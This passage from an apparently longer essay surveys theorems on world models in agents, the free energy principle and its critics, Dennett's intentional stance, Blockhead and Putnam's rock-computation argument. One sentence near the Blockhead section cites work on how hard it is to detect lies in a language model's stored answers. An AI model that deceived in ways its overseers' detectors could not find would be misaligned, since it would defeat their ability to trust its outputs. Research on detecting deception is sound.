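A person with unlimited time and paper could work through any computation, but this weak reading of the premise gives no reason to think that the brain starts with few biases. The no-free-lunch theorem suggests that the brain can't learn quickly without some. Suppose a child had to learn an arbitrary rule about things with 30 yes-or-no features. There are about a billion combinations, and seeing them all at one a second would take 34 years. Children learn much faster than this, so they must start with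 suitable biases, and the world must have structure that the biases fit. The argument about AI also depends on these biases being simple enough for engineers to reproduce. That may be true, but it needs evidence from neuroscience and from attempts to build such systems.

### Whether capable agents must have a model of the world

Other theorems concern what a successful agent must contain. The best known is in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). A regulator is anything that keeps a system's outcomes steady, such as a thermostat. They call it optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how unpredictable they are. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action as a function of the system's state.

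The proof starts with a regulator whose actions in some state lead sometimes to one outcome and sometimes to another. Shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would make the outcomes more predictable, so this regulator isn't optimal. An optimal regulator therefore always gets the same outcome in a given state. If several actions produce that outcome, it can use just one of them.

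The theorem supports the paper's title only because Conant and Ashby count any function from states to actions as a model. A regulator that always does the same thing therefore counts as a model if doing so is optimal. They also acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models even in this sense, though these are needlessly complex. They note that one might seem able to "make practically any assertion one likes" by adjusting the definitions, but consider their own definition worth stating. They then infer that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must learn by forming models of its environment. The theorem doesn't support this inference if "model" means something the brain could use to predict what will happen.

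Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that holds for every good regulator. Suppose an agent and its environment, when started in certain states, always stay within a set of states that an observer has labelled good. The observer can then interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently in response to what it senses. These beliefs may be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues explain simple robots that do their jobs with no apparent model. An observer with a different idea of which states are good might attribute different beliefs to the same agent.

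In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a much more restrictive theorem. They show that we can work out how an environment behaves from an agent's choices if, for every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1−δ times the best possible. The goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", may have up to n steps and may offer alternative ways to succeed. The environment must have finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and the agent must be able to see which state it is in.

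Suppose a door opens on 70 per cent of attempts. We give a robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can press a red button and then have the door open at most r times in ten attempts, or press a blue button and have it open more than r times. If r is 6, blue is the better bet, with a 65 per cent chance of success. If r is 7, red is better, with 62 per cent. A robot that always makes the better bet therefore switches from blue to red at 7, from which we can infer that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time. For an environment in which some action leads to a given result with probability P, the error of the estimate is at most

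$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If P is 0.5 and the agent's success rate is at least 90 per cent of the best possible, the estimate is within 0.075 of P for goals of up to 101 steps and within 0.024 for goals of up to 1,001.

A robot that always does the same thing can be a model in Conant and Ashby's sense, but it can't meet Richens and colleagues' condition, because different goals require different actions. Their conclusion is also about the environment's real probabilities, whereas Savage's representation theorem lets us attribute beliefs even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing.

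They also identify agents to which the conclusion doesn't apply. An agent that pursues only goals it can achieve in its next step may act optimally even though its choices reveal nothing about the environment's probabilities, because it needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely that action is to work.

The assumption that the agent does well on every goal is demanding, so Richens and colleagues also tested agents that didn't satisfy it. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. This error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

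Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean information that an outsider could extract from an agent's policy. They don't claim that the agent uses this information to plan, so concluding that capable AI systems plan ahead requires a further premise.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and can't fully observe their environment, provided that their chance of success is more than half the best possible. In the proof, an agent that has pressed the right button can then wander at random, because there is no time limit and it will eventually make all the required attempts. The theorem therefore detects only the knowledge used in the first choice between the two bets. Cifuentes thinks that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

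The extension also depends on stating goals in terms of the environment's real states, which the agent may not be able to see, so the agent can achieve a goal without realising it. The conclusion no longer follows if the goals concern only what the agent observes. For example, if every state looks the same, an agent can achieve every achievable goal of this kind without knowing anything about the underlying states.

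## The free energy principle and its tests

Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment. Supporters of the free energy principle give a similar interpretation of anything that persists. Karl Friston and colleagues proposed the principle in 2006 as an account of the brain and later extended it to cells and other physical systems. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, lists some of the debates in which people have since used the principle: where a mind ends, how mind relates to matter, and whether the Earth regulates itself as an organism does.

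### Surprisal plus divergence

Free energy here is a statistical quantity, which takes its name from an analogy with physics. Suppose a shopper knocks on a watermelon to find out whether it is ripe. Let o be the sound she hears and z the melon's hidden condition. Her *generative model*, P(o, z), gives the probability of each combination of sound and condition. After the knock, she assigns a probability Q(z) to each condition. Bayes' rule gives the correct probabilities, P(z|o), but she may not have worked them out. The *variational free energy* of her belief is

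$$F=\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ln Q(z)-\ln P(o,z)\big]$$

where E_Q is an average over the possible conditions, weighted by Q. Since P(o, z) equals P(z|o) multiplied by P(o), we can rewrite this as

$$F=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\ln\frac{Q(z)}{P(z\mid o)}\right]}_{\text{divergence}}+\underbrace{\big(-\ln P(o)\big)}_{\text{surprisal}}$$

The *surprisal* is high if her model makes the sound improbable. The *divergence* measures how far her belief is from the correct one. It is zero if they match and positive otherwise, so free energy is never lower than surprisal, and equals it when her belief is correct.

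Suppose half of all melons are ripe, and that 80 per cent of ripe melons and 20 per cent of unripe ones sound hollow. Half of all melons then sound hollow, so a hollow sound has a surprisal of ln 2, or 0.69. By Bayes' rule, a melon that sounds hollow has an 80 per cent chance of being ripe. If the shopper believes this, her free energy is 0.69. If she ignores the sound and still thinks the chance is 50 per cent, the divergence is 0.22 and her free energy is 0.92.

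Statisticians use free energy because P(o) is often too hard to compute. Finding it means adding up the probabilities of every hidden condition that could have produced the observation. In a method called *variational inference*, they compute F without P(o) and adjust Q until F is as low as possible.

Changing a belief can reduce only the divergence. To reduce surprisal, a system has to act in ways that lead to less surprising observations. In applications of the principle, a surprising state is unusual for that kind of thing, as being out of water is for a fish.

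The equation holds for any Q and any generative model. In *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, Tanabe (2026) warns that the equality between surprisal and the lowest possible free energy is not evidence that a system has a generative model, updates beliefs or minimises anything.

### From persistence to inference

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, ask what a thing must do if it exists. They start with a system whose variables x change according to a fixed rule f, plus random fluctuations ω:

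$$\frac{dx}{dt}=f(x)+\omega$$

The system is in a *steady state* if the probability p(x) of finding it in each state stays the same over time. A marble in a gently shaken bowl is an example. The shaking keeps knocking it up the sides, and it keeps rolling back towards the bottom, where it spends most of its time. In general, the rule has to counteract the fluctuations, or the probabilities would spread out. So apart from some circular motion, the system moves towards states with lower surprisal, −ln p(x).

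The next step divides the variables into internal states μ, external states η and a *Markov blanket* b, such that

$$p(\mu,\eta\mid b)=p(\mu\mid b)\,p(\eta\mid b)$$

Once we know the state of the Markov blanket, knowing the state of the inside gives us no more information about the outside. The blanket consists of sensory states, which the inside does not directly influence, and active states, which the outside does not directly influence.

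Finally, each state of the blanket corresponds to an average internal state and a probability distribution over external states. If we can work out the distribution from the average internal state, we can treat that internal state as encoding a belief about the external states.

*Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2021) applies the principle to a mercury thermometer. The room's temperature is the external state, the height of the column is the internal state, and the temperature and volume of the mercury form the Markov blanket. Once we know the volume, knowing the room's temperature adds no information about the height. Each average height corresponds to a range of likely room temperatures, so we can regard the thermometer either as responding to heat or as inferring how warm the room is.

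If we define Q as the correct distribution over external states, the divergence is zero by definition, and free energy equals surprisal. A system that moves towards lower surprisal then also moves towards lower free energy. This holds whether or not the thermometer calculates anything.

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) presents a newer version of the argument that applies to whole trajectories and doesn't assume a steady state. The paper cautions that an outside observer can measure only the blanket, so we can say only that it "looks as if" the inside is inferring the outside.

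### Theories of the brain that could be false

*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) mentions two *process theories*, which describe how a system might minimise free energy. In *predictive coding*, parts of the brain predict the signals they are about to receive and use the errors to correct their predictions. In *active inference*, an agent chooses actions by minimising *expected* free energy, which is lower for actions likely to lead to preferred outcomes or provide information.

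Neuroscientists could refute predictive coding by finding that the relevant circuits carry no error signals. The free energy principle would still hold, because it applies to any brain that persists, however it works. Evidence for predictive coding is therefore not evidence for the principle. Friston and colleagues make much the same distinction in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*. They call the principle "(almost) tautological" and say that it isn't falsifiable as a mathematical statement, but that anyone who commits to a specific generative model has a falsifiable theory. They compare it with the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't explain how to throw a ball but can be used to simulate a particular throw.

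Expected free energy also does not always determine how a system is organised inside. Tanabe compares two networks of three units. In the first, the units form a single loop. In the second, two units send signals to each other and the third sends signals to itself. When all three units are on, the two networks have the same probabilities for what happens next, so one standard version of expected free energy is the same for both. But under integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, only the first is an integrated whole.

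### Counterexamples to the original argument

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, examined the general argument that Friston published in 2013 and noticed that he and his colleagues had used two definitions of a blanket. One requires that the inside and the outside never influence each other directly, and the other requires that they be statistically independent once we know the blanket's state. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither condition implies the other.

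An unheated room shows how the first can hold without the second. The outdoor air warms or cools a wall, and the wall warms or cools the room. Suppose we know the wall is at 10 degrees. If the room is warmer, the wall has probably been cooling, so it is probably cold outside. So we can learn something about the outdoor air from the room's temperature even when we know the wall's. If all three temperatures adjust at the same rate and fluctuate equally strongly, the correlation between indoor and outdoor temperatures, given the wall's, is about −0.04. This correlation disappears if we know the wall's whole history, which is an advantage of working with trajectories.

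Friston's argument also required a distribution Q that depends only on the internal state and makes the system's movements a descent on free energy. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems that have a blanket under both definitions but no such Q. They also showed that even when a suitable Q exists, it can be arbitrarily far from the correct distribution. The divergence between the two can have zero slope at any value, so Friston was wrong to infer from its zero slope that it must be at its minimum of zero.

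Later versions of the argument avoid these counterexamples by letting beliefs depend on the *most likely* internal state given the blanket. Biehl and colleagues point out that we can calculate that state from the blanket alone, so it is unclear in what sense the inside encodes the belief.

In their reply, Friston and colleagues accepted that early accounts had not made clear that the principle applies only when both conditions hold. They argued that the size of the divergence doesn't matter as long as it is roughly constant, since raising a whole landscape by the same amount leaves its slopes unchanged, but they conceded that nothing guarantees it will be constant. On their account, we can always read a system that settles into a steady state as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference".

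On an exact reading of the free energy principle, a system's beliefs are correct by definition, but nobody can specify their form. On the approximate reading, we can write the beliefs down, but they may be badly wrong. So a system's persistence doesn't show that it represents its surroundings accurately in any form we could check.

### How common blankets are

If few systems have Markov blankets, the principle applies to few systems. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera and colleagues (2022) studied linear systems with random fluctuations and weak connections, and found that blankets arise only when the connections are sparse in the right way. Raja and colleagues argued in 2021 that some interesting systems have no blanket, and that imposing one after the fact lets a theorist redescribe any dynamics as inference. They called this "the Markov blanket trick".

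*One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies that Raja and colleagues' argument is valid but has a false premise. It cites work suggesting that as systems gain more variables, the probability of finding a blanket between parts of them approaches 1. These blankets are "soft", meaning they let some dependence through. This widens the principle's scope, but if nearly every part of a large system has a soft blanket, having one doesn't distinguish an organism from its surroundings.

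Flames and organisms are difficult cases because their boundaries move and matter passes through them. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes many of the objections to earlier work's focus on static blankets and proposes blankets that can move.

### Boundaries in a model and in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues object to what people infer from Markov blankets, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced as a feature of statistical models. Suppose that, in a model, smoking leads to tar in the lungs and tar leads to cancer. Once we know how much tar there is, knowing whether someone smokes doesn't help us predict cancer, so tar is the Markov blanket of cancer. If we add another way for smoking to cause cancer, tar alone is no longer the blanket. The blanket depends on the model, and nobody would conclude that tar is a physical boundary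 around cancer.

Bruineberg and colleagues call these *Pearl blankets*. They contrast them with *Friston blankets*, which are supposed to be real boundaries between a system and its environment, such as a cell membrane. They argue that Pearl blankets are well established but don't settle where a mind ends, and that Friston blankets might, but only with further metaphysical assumptions that the mathematics doesn't supply.

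Critics including Bruineberg and colleagues accuse supporters of the free energy principle of confusing the map with the territory, or mistaking features of a scientist's model for features of the world. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston reply in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022) that the principle is a map of the part of the territory that itself behaves like a map. They argue that the scientist's model describes a system whose internal states carry information about its surroundings, so those states are a second model, which supporters don't confuse with the scientist's.

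This answer works for a weak sense of "model". Ramstead and colleagues say that anything coupled to something else models it in a "very trivial sense", because the state of one can serve as an estimate of the state of the other. They suggest "estimator" might be a better word than "belief". A thermometer is an estimator in this sense. But a claim about where a mind ends needs a stronger sense of "model", or a separate argument that estimating is enough for having a mind.

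### A test on self-replicating chemical spots

In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (October 2026), Pearson tested whether simple lifelike structures have Markov blankets. Friston had argued in 2013 that when systems interact only through short-range forces, distant systems must be independent given what lies between them. Pearson simulated two chemicals that spread across a surface. One is a constantly replenished fuel, and the other turns the fuel into more of itself, forming spots that grow, divide, compete for fuel and die.

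For each spot, Pearson measured the average concentration of this chemical in the spot's core and in a ring just outside its boundary. The main candidate for the blanket was the flux, the net amount of each chemical crossing the boundary. If it were a blanket, the core and the ring would be independent once we knew the flux. Pearson measured their remaining dependence in nats, a unit of information, using 96,315 observations of spots from one long run. A value of zero would mean that the core and the ring were independent given the flux.

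| What we know | Dependence between core and ring (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flux across the boundary | 0.130 |
| Concentrations at the boundary | 0.061 |

Accounting for the flux increased the dependence by 73 per cent. A simpler test, which detects only straight-line relationships, found that accounting for the flux removed just 38 to 40 per cent of the shared variation. Another 2,500 runs, with about 1.4 million observations, gave similar results.

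Pearson explains that the flux depends on the difference between the concentrations inside and outside. Two dice rolls are independent, but if we know that they add up to seven, we can work out one from the other. Similarly, fixing the flux makes the two concentrations dependent. Fixing the concentrations at the boundary avoids this problem, but it removed only about a fifth of the dependence.

Pearson also tried a thicker blanket, a band of the surrounding chemicals about as thick as a spot's radius. Given the state of this band, the spot's core was almost independent of everything tested beyond it. But the same was true of equal-sized disks placed where there were no spots, and these needed a band only two-thirds as thick. The independence therefore comes mainly from how the chemicals diffuse, and is not special to the spots.

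Pearson also built a generative model and computed a variational free energy for each spot. The free energy rose as a spot approached division and fell afterwards, as one might expect if the spots were making inferences. But it had a correlation of 0.93 with a much simpler measure of how far a spot's profile departed from the average profile. The simulation's equations contain no beliefs. Pearson concludes that this pattern in the free energy is not evidence of inference, because a flexible model can fit almost any smooth system.

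If having a blanket only means having a boundary and exchanging material across it, the spots trivially have one. If it means that the boundary makes inside and outside independent, the claim that the spots have one could have been true, but it failed for both boundary measures. The simulation doesn't rule out every blanket, because Pearson used averages taken at a single moment and the chemistry is deterministic, whereas Friston's theory concerns the complete state of a system with random fluctuations. Averaging alone can't create dependence if the boundaries are fixed, but a richer description of the boundary might remove more of the dependence.

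### Priors that make any behaviour optimal

Friston has also written that, for any reward function and any choices, some prior beliefs make those choices Bayes optimal. He cites Wald's complete class theorem, but it covers only undominated decision rules. The farmer choosing among rice, millet and wheat is a counterexample to his claim, since no probability of a wet year makes wheat her best choice.

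The statement becomes true if her prior can also include beliefs about what each crop will yield. If she is convinced that wheat will do better than anything else this year, she should plant wheat. Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI can follow any policy under some universal prior relies on similar freedom in choosing the prior. But with such priors allowed, the statement doesn't need Wald's theorem and excludes no behaviour. It can still be a useful starting point for explaining a patient's strange choices by unusual beliefs, if there is independent evidence that the patient has them.

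In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston and colleagues argue that certain systems will appear to follow Bayesian decision theory, minimising expected cost while gathering information. The cost of a series of sensory states is its surprisal, which measures how improbable the series is for that kind of system. So whatever a system typically experiences counts as what it prefers. Shah's construction similarly derives an agent's utilities from its policy.

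In the 2023 post *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that people can want things they don't expect and expect things they don't want. For example, a patient with a chronic illness may expect to be in pain tomorrow but want not to be.

### Whether a tautology can be useful

Byrnes' main complaint is that the principle is an unfalsifiable tautology. Any consequence of the principle also follows from the premises that prove it, so nobody needs to mention the principle. To check a claim that the principle implies organisms do something, Byrnes suggests trying to think of a very simple self-maintaining system that doesn't do it. A basic thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady without learning anything, so the principle can't imply that all self-regulating systems learn.

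Byrnes thinks some tautologies are useful. Noether's theorem, which links each continuous symmetry in the laws of physics to a conserved quantity, is also a tautology in this sense, though a physicist who tried to avoid it would have to keep proving it again. But Byrnes has yet to see a concrete claim about how the brain works that was easier to discuss with the free energy principle than without it.

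Byrnes gives the example of a thermostat and a heater. In the language of active inference, the thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature and the heater makes the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what happens if the thermostat's spring sticks, if two thermostats must both call for heat before the heater comes on, or if the heater can start only once an hour. An engineer who thinks of the device as a feedback controller can answer these questions easily, but Byrnes expects them to be much harder to answer in the language of prediction. That language also obscures the difference between a thermostat and a weather-forecasting supercomputer, which really does predict.

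Byrnes accepts that the human cortex predicts its inputs and learns from its errors. This is a substantive hypothesis that might be false, and Byrnes notes that people proposed it long before the free energy principle.

*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) argues that control theory suits machines designed by engineers better than it suits brains and trained neural networks. A general framework could help people reason about future AI systems whose design they don't yet know. The reply also argues that active inference describes animals better than reinforcement learning does, because active inference is more general and includes a form of reinforcement learning as a special case. But the more general theory predicts less about a particular lizard until somebody specifies its preferences and generative model. The reply accepts that finding which algorithm best predicts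 the lizard's behaviour is ordinary scientific work.

Beren Millidge, one of Aguilera's co-authors, had already considered how to judge an unfalsifiable principle. According to the principle of least action, a moving object follows a path that minimises the action, a quantity physicists calculate from a function called the Lagrangian. One can presumably find a Lagrangian to fit any law of motion. In *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle*, Millidge (2020) invents a rival, the "Principle of Prime Action", by which the action is always a prime number. One can always find a Lagrangian to fit this too, so neither principle can be refuted.

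Millidge prefers least action because its Lagrangians tend to be simple, and suspects, without having done the calculation, that those of prime action would not be. The universal prior could make this comparison precise for a given reference machine. Least action also makes predictions once we have a Lagrangian, because it usually picks out the path an object will take between two nearby points. Prime action would still make hardly any, because countless paths have an action of exactly seven, which is only one of the primes.

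The free energy principle resembles least action in this respect, because a generative model yields equations that researchers can simulate. But least action also unified classical mechanics and led to new physics. Millidge thought it too early to tell whether the free energy principle had produced comparable advances.

Millidge also argued that people can test whether the principle applies to a given system. Taken literally, the steady state condition excludes every organism, because organisms age and die. The condition might still be a close enough approximation, just as astronomers can treat a planet as a single point without much error. But when Millidge wrote, nobody knew how far a system could depart from the conditions before the results failed.

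Ramstead and colleagues accept that their mathematics formalises a truism: "on average, systems will do what it is that they do on average". They value it because it lets them write many core equations of physics in a common form. Andrews (2021) argues in *The math is not the territory* that both supporters and critics have largely misjudged the principle.

### Neurons that learned to play Pong

*A reply to Byrnes* answers the demand for a useful claim about the brain with one experiment. In 2022, Kagan and colleagues grew human and rodent neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a simulation of the video game Pong, in a system they called DishBrain. The electrodes signalled the ball's position to the neurons, whose activity moved the paddle. When the paddle hit the ball, the neurons received predictable stimulation, and when it missed, they received random stimulation. Kagan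 and colleagues reported apparent learning within five minutes of play, but not in control conditions. Learning also depended on structured feedback about the results of the neurons' activity.

Kagan and colleagues hypothesised that neurons would change their activity to make their inputs more predictable. This could have been false, so the result is evidence for it. But the hypothesis does not follow from the free energy principle. If the neurons had kept missing, random stimulation would have been typical for them, and a theorist could have described them as minimising free energy relative to a model in which such stimulation was probable. To predict learning, Kagan and colleagues also had to assume that neurons favour regular inputs over random ones and can adapt within minutes.

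The reply itself treats active inference as inspired by the principle rather than derived from it. The principle concerns what a system's internal states imply about its surroundings at the same moment, whereas active inference adds beliefs about the future, which serve as goals. The reply presents DishBrain as evidence that neural tissue does make this transition.

A simpler possible explanation is that random stimulation disrupts the preceding pattern of activity, while regular stimulation leaves it intact. Patterns that led to hitting the ball would then survive, even if the neurons predicted nothing. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by looking for regular stimulation that disrupts activity as much as random stimulation does, and testing whether the neurons still learn with it.

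## Describing systems as if they had beliefs and desires

Supporters of the free energy principle infer beliefs from a system's internal states, whereas the philosopher Daniel Dennett started from its behaviour. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do, which he calls stances. In the *physical stance*, we rely on the laws of physics and what the thing is made of, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the *design stance*, we assume that the thing works as its designer intended, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

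Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and abundantly from the intentional stance is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word", and that there is nothing more to having beliefs than being predictable in this way.

### The lectern and the thermostat

Dennett himself raises the obvious objection that if something is a believer whenever it behaves as a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would, then everything is a believer. Suppose a lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. If it were rational, it would stay where it is, which is what lecterns do.

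Dennett excludes the lectern because the intentional stance gives us no predictive power we didn't already have. We knew it would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. Shah's utility function is likewise tailored to a policy we already know.

Dennett's rules leave us less choice when we describe people and animals. Under them, we attribute to a system belief in the truths that are relevant to its interests and available through its experience, along with basic desires such as those for survival, food and comfort. A false belief or a strange desire needs a special explanation. These rules are the added premise that makes it possible for the intentional stance to give false predictions. In chess, for example, Dennett estimates that the stance usually rules out about 90 per cent of the legal moves. A program that moved at random would have a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of choosing from the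 remaining tenth forty times in a row.

Dennett argues that we are free to take the intentional stance or not, but that whether it works is a matter of fact. One objection is that its predictive power seems to depend on who is predicting. An engineer can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, and Robert Nozick imagined Martians clever enough to predict people without mentioning them either, by tracking every particle. Dennett replies that these Martians would miss something objective. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with any of countless finger movements and tones of voice, and the effect on the market will be the same. Someone who sees only the particles doesn't see what these orders have in common.

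The thermostat is a harder case than the lectern, because the intentional stance does predict what it will do. Dennett grants it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. But the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it ties its beliefs to temperature. Suppose we give it the ability to see people shivering, some knowledge of geography, and a way to buy its own fuel. The more we add, the fewer other jobs it could do, and the fewer interpretations fit it. Dennett thinks there is no point along the way at which real belief begins.

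*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proved how little the stance excludes without rules like Dennett's. In the paper, an interpretation of a system consists of an imagined environment that the system believes it is in and an event that counts as success. The interpretation is allowed if the system's policy maximises its chance of succeeding at least once. Every policy has such an interpretation, if only a trivial one in which success is impossible whatever the system does. Every deterministic policy is also uniquely optimal in some imagined environment, for example one where any departure from the policy makes success impossible.

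Requiring the system to update its beliefs consistently does not by itself exclude any more interpretations. McGregor and his co-authors prove that if an interpretation is allowed now, a suitably updated version of it will be allowed later. (The update follows Bayes' rule, but assumes that the system has not yet succeeded.) The requirement can exclude something only if we also limit the system, for instance by giving it no memory. They acknowledge that their framework can't identify which interpretations are better, and so leaves out Dennett's point that the stance is more productive for some systems than for others. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking an interpretation against the system's physical dynamics as well as its behaviour.

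### Compression as the test of a pattern

A decade later, in *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) described more exactly what the Martians miss. He printed six rectangles of 900 dots, all made by a program that drew five black squares separated by white ones and then added varying amounts of random noise. In one rectangle the squares are almost perfect, and in another nobody can see them.

Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than this list, whether or not anyone can find it. If nine dots don't fit the squares, we can describe the squares and then list the exceptions at about ten bits each, for a little over 90 bits in total. If a quarter of the dots don't fit, listing the 225 exceptions takes 2,250 bits, which is longer than the full list. A more efficient code can reduce the total to about 730 bits,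 so the squares are still a real pattern, but describing them saves much less.

Dennett argues that giving a noisy picture a short name, such as "F", does not shorten its description, because a general system of names would have to cover every possible picture, and the names would then need up to 900 bits. Likewise, "this system wants to do whatever its policy dictates" describes nothing until we add the policy.

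Different people can find different real patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines two people who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern with many exceptions, and Brown uses a complicated one with few. Both get rich, and there may be no fact about whose pattern is correct.

His main example of compression is the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off. A cell is on at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on now, stays as it is if exactly two are on, and is off otherwise. Mathematicians have proved that these cells can form a universal computer, which could play chess. Anyone could predict its next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who realised that it was playing chess could instead predict the move by looking for a good one. The intentional stance is therefore useful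 here even though the physics of this world is completely known.

### Bennett's unity condition

A thermostat still counts as having beliefs and desires under Dennett's test. Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who shared most of Dennett's views, argues for a stricter test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993). Under his *unity condition*, we may attribute beliefs and desires only if doing so unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common.

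Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One link between stimulus and movement covers all its behaviour, so we have no reason to mention what it wants. The same is true of a thermostat. Another animal responds to various smells and sounds by running, swimming or climbing. No single stimulus or form of movement is common to all these cases, but in each one the animal can get food, and does. Saying that it wants food captures this pattern, which a list of mechanisms would miss.

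The condition also helps determine what an animal believes. An animal that snaps at flies might sometimes catch a bit of bark blown past by the wind. It may have mistaken the bark for a fly, or it may only want something small and dark. Bennett suggests looking at the rest of its behaviour to decide. If it hunts flies in other ways and ignores bark on every other occasion, it probably wanted a fly and made a mistake.

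This criterion excludes more than Dennett's, and a biologist can refute an attribution by finding one simple trigger behind the behaviour. Bennett concedes that the criterion is a matter of degree, because behaviour can be more or less unified. Researchers have also proposed numerical tests that compare descriptions of a system as an agent with simpler descriptions.

### The lookup-table machine

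Ned Block argued that no test of behaviour is enough to show that a system is intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. A machine, which philosophers call *Blockhead*, stores the list. Each time someone types a sentence, it finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line.

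Nobody could build Block's machine, because even with only 100 possible remarks at each of 30 turns, it would need 10⁶⁰ branches. But the list is finite, and the machine would reply sensibly to anything. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays brilliant games against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Games played this way are not evidence that the man himself is brilliant.

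Block claims only that at least one kind of processing, looking up stored answers, doesn't count as intelligent. He does not require a mind to work as ours does, and would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but processed information differently.

Blockhead would count as a believer under Dennett's criterion, since we could predict its replies very well by asking what a sensible person would say. Requiring compression wouldn't exclude it either, because the conversations have a pattern even though the machine stores them one by one. To exclude Blockhead, we have to look inside it or ask how it came about. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use a similar example, a table of a language model's stored answers. Some of the answers might be lies, but nobody could find them by studying the table's internal codes,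 because no pattern in the codes separates lies from truths.

### Whether a rock runs every program

A parallel argument threatens the idea that brains or machines compute anything in particular. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of program that moves between a fixed number of states. Suppose the program alternates between states A and B, once a minute. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so call its states in four successive minutes r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. Now define

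$$A=r_1\text{ or }r_3,\qquad B=r_2\text{ or }r_4$$

The rock goes through A, B, A, B, as the program requires. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its moving molecules must match the program's structure.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a program also specifies what would happen in other circumstances. Putnam's definitions cover only what the rock actually did, so they give no reason to think the rock would have followed the program if it had started in another state.

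Chalmers found that this requirement wasn't enough. Take a rock that contains a reliable clock and a dial that could have been set differently. For each dial setting and each time, we can match the rock's physical state to the state the program would have reached from the corresponding start. The rock then meets all the conditions for implementing any automaton without inputs. So Chalmers added that different parts of the program's state must correspond to different parts of the object, and that these parts must affect one another as the program specifies. A program with 100 binary variables needs 100 such parts, and they have to interact correctly in all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of their values. On this account, every object implements some simple computation, but very few implement a program as complex as the word processor WordStar.

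It is harder to keep attributions of belief from being vacuous. McGregor and colleagues' interpretations, like Shah's utility function, already fit everything the system would do in other circumstances, so requiring that fit does not exclude them. We also have to restrict which beliefs and goals we can attribute. As Chalmers's second requirement suggests, we could exclude a lectern by requiring a system to have separate beliefs and desires that combine in many ways, so that changing one belief alters its behaviour across many tasks.

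### Whether agency depends on the observer's choices

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of prior commitments. They start from a definition of an agent with four conditions, and argue that each requires a choice:

- An agent has a boundary. Niels Bohr noted that a stick in someone's hand may or may not count as part of the person, depending on what they are doing with it.
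- It is the source of its own actions. A bird that flaps its wings seems to qualify, while a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not. But the answer can change with the variables we include in a causal model.
- It has a goal. We could describe a broken thermostat that always gives the same output as having the goal of giving that output. We need some further principle to decide which goals are meaningful.
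- It adapts. A system that always responds to the same input in the same way is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if adapting means changing the rule.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of reference point arbitrary, at least for goals. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of frames for later work.

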